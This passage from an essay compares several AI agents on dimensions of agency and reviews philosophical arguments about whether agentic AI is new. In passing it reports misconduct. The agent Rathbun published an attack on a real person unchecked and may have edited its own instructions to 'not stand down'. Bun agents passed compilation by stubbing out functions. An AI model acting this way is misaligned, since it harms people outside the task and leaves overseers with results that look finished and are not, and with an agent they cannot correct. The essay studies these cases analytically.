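| System | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Acting for reasons |
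|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | High: its search compared where different moves would lead | Minimal †: it chose its own moves but could not take up a new goal | Low †: it could affect only the game | Good within a game †: it searched many moves ahead | None: it could not consider why it preferred a move |
| Bun agents | At least minimal: they kept fixing errors until the tests passed | Slight: they waited for a workflow to start them, then chose their next steps | Low: they changed real software, but Sumner supervised | Good as a group: a shared guide held 1,448 files together | Unclear: they wrote down reasons, which may not have been the real ones |
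| Shopping agent | At least minimal: it looks for a product that fits the request | Below minimal: it waits for a user to ask | Moderate: it can spend her money, but people deliver the goods | Short: one purchase in several steps | Unclear: its choice fits her request, but it may not consider why |
| Shopkeeper (Claudius) | At least minimal: it kept trying to sell things, though it often put niceness before profit | Moderate: it looked for suppliers by itself, but Anthropic set its main goal | Low: it set prices, but people stocked the fridge and approved later purchases | Long but unreliable: it ended discounts and soon brought them back | Unclear: it accepted a good argument and then ignored it |
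| OpenClaw agent (MJ Rathbun) | At least minimal: it tried several ways to get its code accepted | Moderate: it ran for days and could edit its own instructions | Moderate: it published an attack, apparently without anyone checking it | Short: it did research, wrote a post and linked to it | Unclear: its accusation and apology may both have copied human ones |
| Moltbook agents | Weak: many had no obvious aim beyond taking part | Minimal for some: a timer woke them, but owners directed many others | Low: their posts had little lasting effect on other agents | Little: they read, posted and stopped | Little evidence: owners may have supplied the reasons |

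All six cases pass Dung's threshold for being an agent, though the Moltbook agents barely do. None of them clearly acts for reasons. The five that run on language models can generate reasons, which AlphaGo could not. This ability makes them harder to judge, but it doesn't show that they act for reasons.

The systems differ most in autonomy and efficacy, and these differences depend heavily on what people set up around the model. The Moltbook agents meet Dung's minimum for autonomy only because of a timer. With a timer, the shopping agent would meet it too, without being any more intelligent. Similarly, Claudius would have had more efficacy if Anthropic had let it buy stock without asking.

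The six cases are hard to rank. Claudius was more autonomous than the shopping agent and worked over a much longer period, but the shopping agent can complete a purchase without further approval. AlphaGo plans better than both but can affect less than either. Rathbun was the most harmful system, though its plan was unremarkable. It was dangerous because it could publish things about a real person and nobody stopped it.

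Dung's definition of high efficacy fits these cases poorly because it requires action on the physical world. A false accusation online can get someone fired, and a company's AI agent might transfer a million dollars, without any physical action. A better measure would be how much an agent can change before it needs a person's approval.

### What the profiles leave out

Neither Dung's list nor Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's includes authority, which depends on what other people have permitted. The shopping agent's profile would be the same if its user had never authorised the purchase, and whether or not Amazon allowed the agent on its site. Rathbun's scores would not have changed if its operator had put their name on the blog, but Shambaugh would have known whom to hold responsible.

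Legal standing is left out of the dimensions for the same reason. If Argentina passed its bill and a firm put Claudius in charge of an automated company, Claudius could make contracts in the company's name without scoring higher on any dimension.

Dung leaves out moral agency on purpose, because he thinks something can act without being able to act on moral reasons. That seems right, and a high score does not show that a system deserves blame. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the scores to decide how people should oversee a system. A system that does a single task by itself might need only periodic review, while a highly autonomous one may need constant monitoring and a way to override it.

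Leaving out social life is a bigger problem, because social life affects what the agents themselves do. For example, scoring agents one at a time would miss the collective bias in the naming game. Scoring the whole group as a single system would not show whether its members followed norms or only copied one another.

### Old agents with a new engine

Botti extends his complaint about the new vocabulary to the designs. IBM, for example, describes a smart home in which an "agentic" system coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, the lights and the appliances to save energy, which he considers an ordinary multi-agent system. He also points out that developers now build agents that divide a job among other agents, a design that appears in the older literature. Language-model agents sometimes get stuck asking one another questions, and he thinks existing work on coordination could explain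 many of these loops. That work might also have helped prevent the nighttime exchanges about "eternal transcendence" between Claudius and Seymour Cash.

Botti accepts that language models made agents much more capable. Older belief-desire-intention agents could use only the plans that programmers had written into their libraries. A language model can take an instruction nobody anticipated, break it into steps and write the code for them.

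His case for continuity is strong as a point about engineering, but it does not rule out an important change. Some of the old definitions are broad enough to include a thermostat, so two systems can both fit them and still differ in important ways.

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) objects instead that the word "agent" covers very different systems. For example, two papers at the same AI conference both described their subject as agents, but one connected several language models to make medical decisions, and the other trained agents by trial and error to play games such as hide and seek. A test designed for one could be useless for the other. Wooldridge and Jennings had already warned in 1995 that "agent" could become a "noise term".

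Bent would reserve the word "agent" for systems that change their surroundings in a lasting and measurable way, pursue goals through several steps, and keep track of the state of their surroundings between interactions. A robot vacuum cleaner meets these requirements, unlike a simple chatbot, but it gets the lowest level on three of Bent's five graded dimensions. Bent uses the term "agenticness" for what these dimensions measure and avoids "agency", which implies acting intentionally and meaningfully in a social or moral setting.

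That precaution is sensible and would have prevented some of the confusion over Floridi's proposal. But it doesn't show whether the newest systems are different in kind, because people can use a word loosely for both old and new things.

### Agency rebuilt in machines

Haidemariam (2026), in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, argues that agentic AI is not a mere extension of earlier agents but a "reconstitution of agency itself" in computers. Older systems looked for the best way to reach a goal that someone had given them. Agentic systems, on this view, can also revise the goal. Haidemariam calls this synthetic teleology, from the philosophical term for explaining things by their purposes, and writes it as:

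*G*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*G*ₜ, *S*ₜ, Δₜ, *E*ₜ)

Here *G* is the goal, *S* is what the system can detect about its situation, Δ is the gap between the intended and actual results, and *E* stands for constraints such as safety rules and budgets. The function *f* uses all four to produce the next goal. Suppose an agent sets out to write a survey of agentic AI in finance but finds very few papers. It then decides to survey agentic AI in general, with a section on finance. Haidemariam argues that the agent has changed its goal and not only its method.

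A critic could reply that the agent is still trying to produce a useful survey for its user. A research assistant who widened the topic for the same reason would be showing initiative, but we would not say she had acquired a purpose of her own. Whether the agent revised its goal or only its means depends on how broadly we describe the goal, the problem Rajcic and Søgaard raised with their example of the hungry mouse.

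The Bun rewrite suggests another difficulty with Haidemariam's proposal to measure the coherence of goal revisions partly by whether they reduce the gap Δ. When Bun's agents used empty functions to get the code to compile, the gap shrank only because they had lowered the standard. Haidemariam could answer that the constraints should forbid such shortcuts, but here the constraint came from Sumner, so he was the one who kept the original purpose in view.

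Haidemariam's position is also closer to Botti's than the word "reconstitution" suggests. The paper traces agentic AI to agents that managed business processes in the 1990s, describes the latest stage as a convergence of older lines of work, and classifies systems that adjust their own goals as still emerging.

### When a difference of degree becomes one of kind

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, offers a way to test claims that a form of agency is new. It describes each agent by its profile across seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing all this fairly independently. A sponge larva looking for a place to settle on a reef and a robot vacuum cleaner both have low levels of these capacities. Chai and Railton suggest that clusters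 of similar profiles might correspond to different types of agent.

A few similar scores would not be enough to make a type. A chihuahua is closer in weight to a cat than to a Great Dane, yet dogs are a kind of animal and "small pets" are not. Dogs share a great many traits, hardly anything falls between dogs and cats, and common descent explains why the traits go together. By the same standard, AI agents would differ in kind from earlier software agents if:

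- they resembled one another in several respects at once;
- few systems fell in between;
- something explained why those features occurred together.

The five language-model systems in the table all accept goals in ordinary language, can write out plans and reasons, and could switch to unrelated work if someone changed their instructions. They share these abilities because they are built on language models. But much of this resemblance comes from their generality, which Dung's dimensions don't measure. On the dimensions he does measure, the Moltbook agents differ from the Bun agents about as much as AlphaGo does.

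Language-model agents do worse on the requirement that little falls between a new kind of agent and the existing kinds. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles, Claude with tools scores one point higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on three dimensions and the same on the fourth. A developer can turn a chatbot into an agent by adding a tool, then a memory, then a timer, and no single addition seems to create a new kind of thing. The gap between language-model agents and those of the 1990s is wider, because the older agents' fixed library of plans could not be extended to cover any request a user might type. There is therefore a reasonable case for calling language-model agents a new kind of software agent.

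A new kind of *agency* would require a difference in how these systems come to act. Such a difference would matter most in the column on acting for reasons, where the table's entries are least certain. The table also contains no clear example of an agent choosing its own ends. None of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four systems reaches the top score for goal complexity, which requires an agent to do so, and Chai and Railton say that humans still set most of the goals.

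Haidemariam's thesis would be much stronger if an agent dropped an assigned goal for one that nothing in its instructions favoured, and stuck with the new goal when it became inconvenient. Rathbun may have come closest to changing its own direction, if it added "Don't stand down" to its instructions itself.
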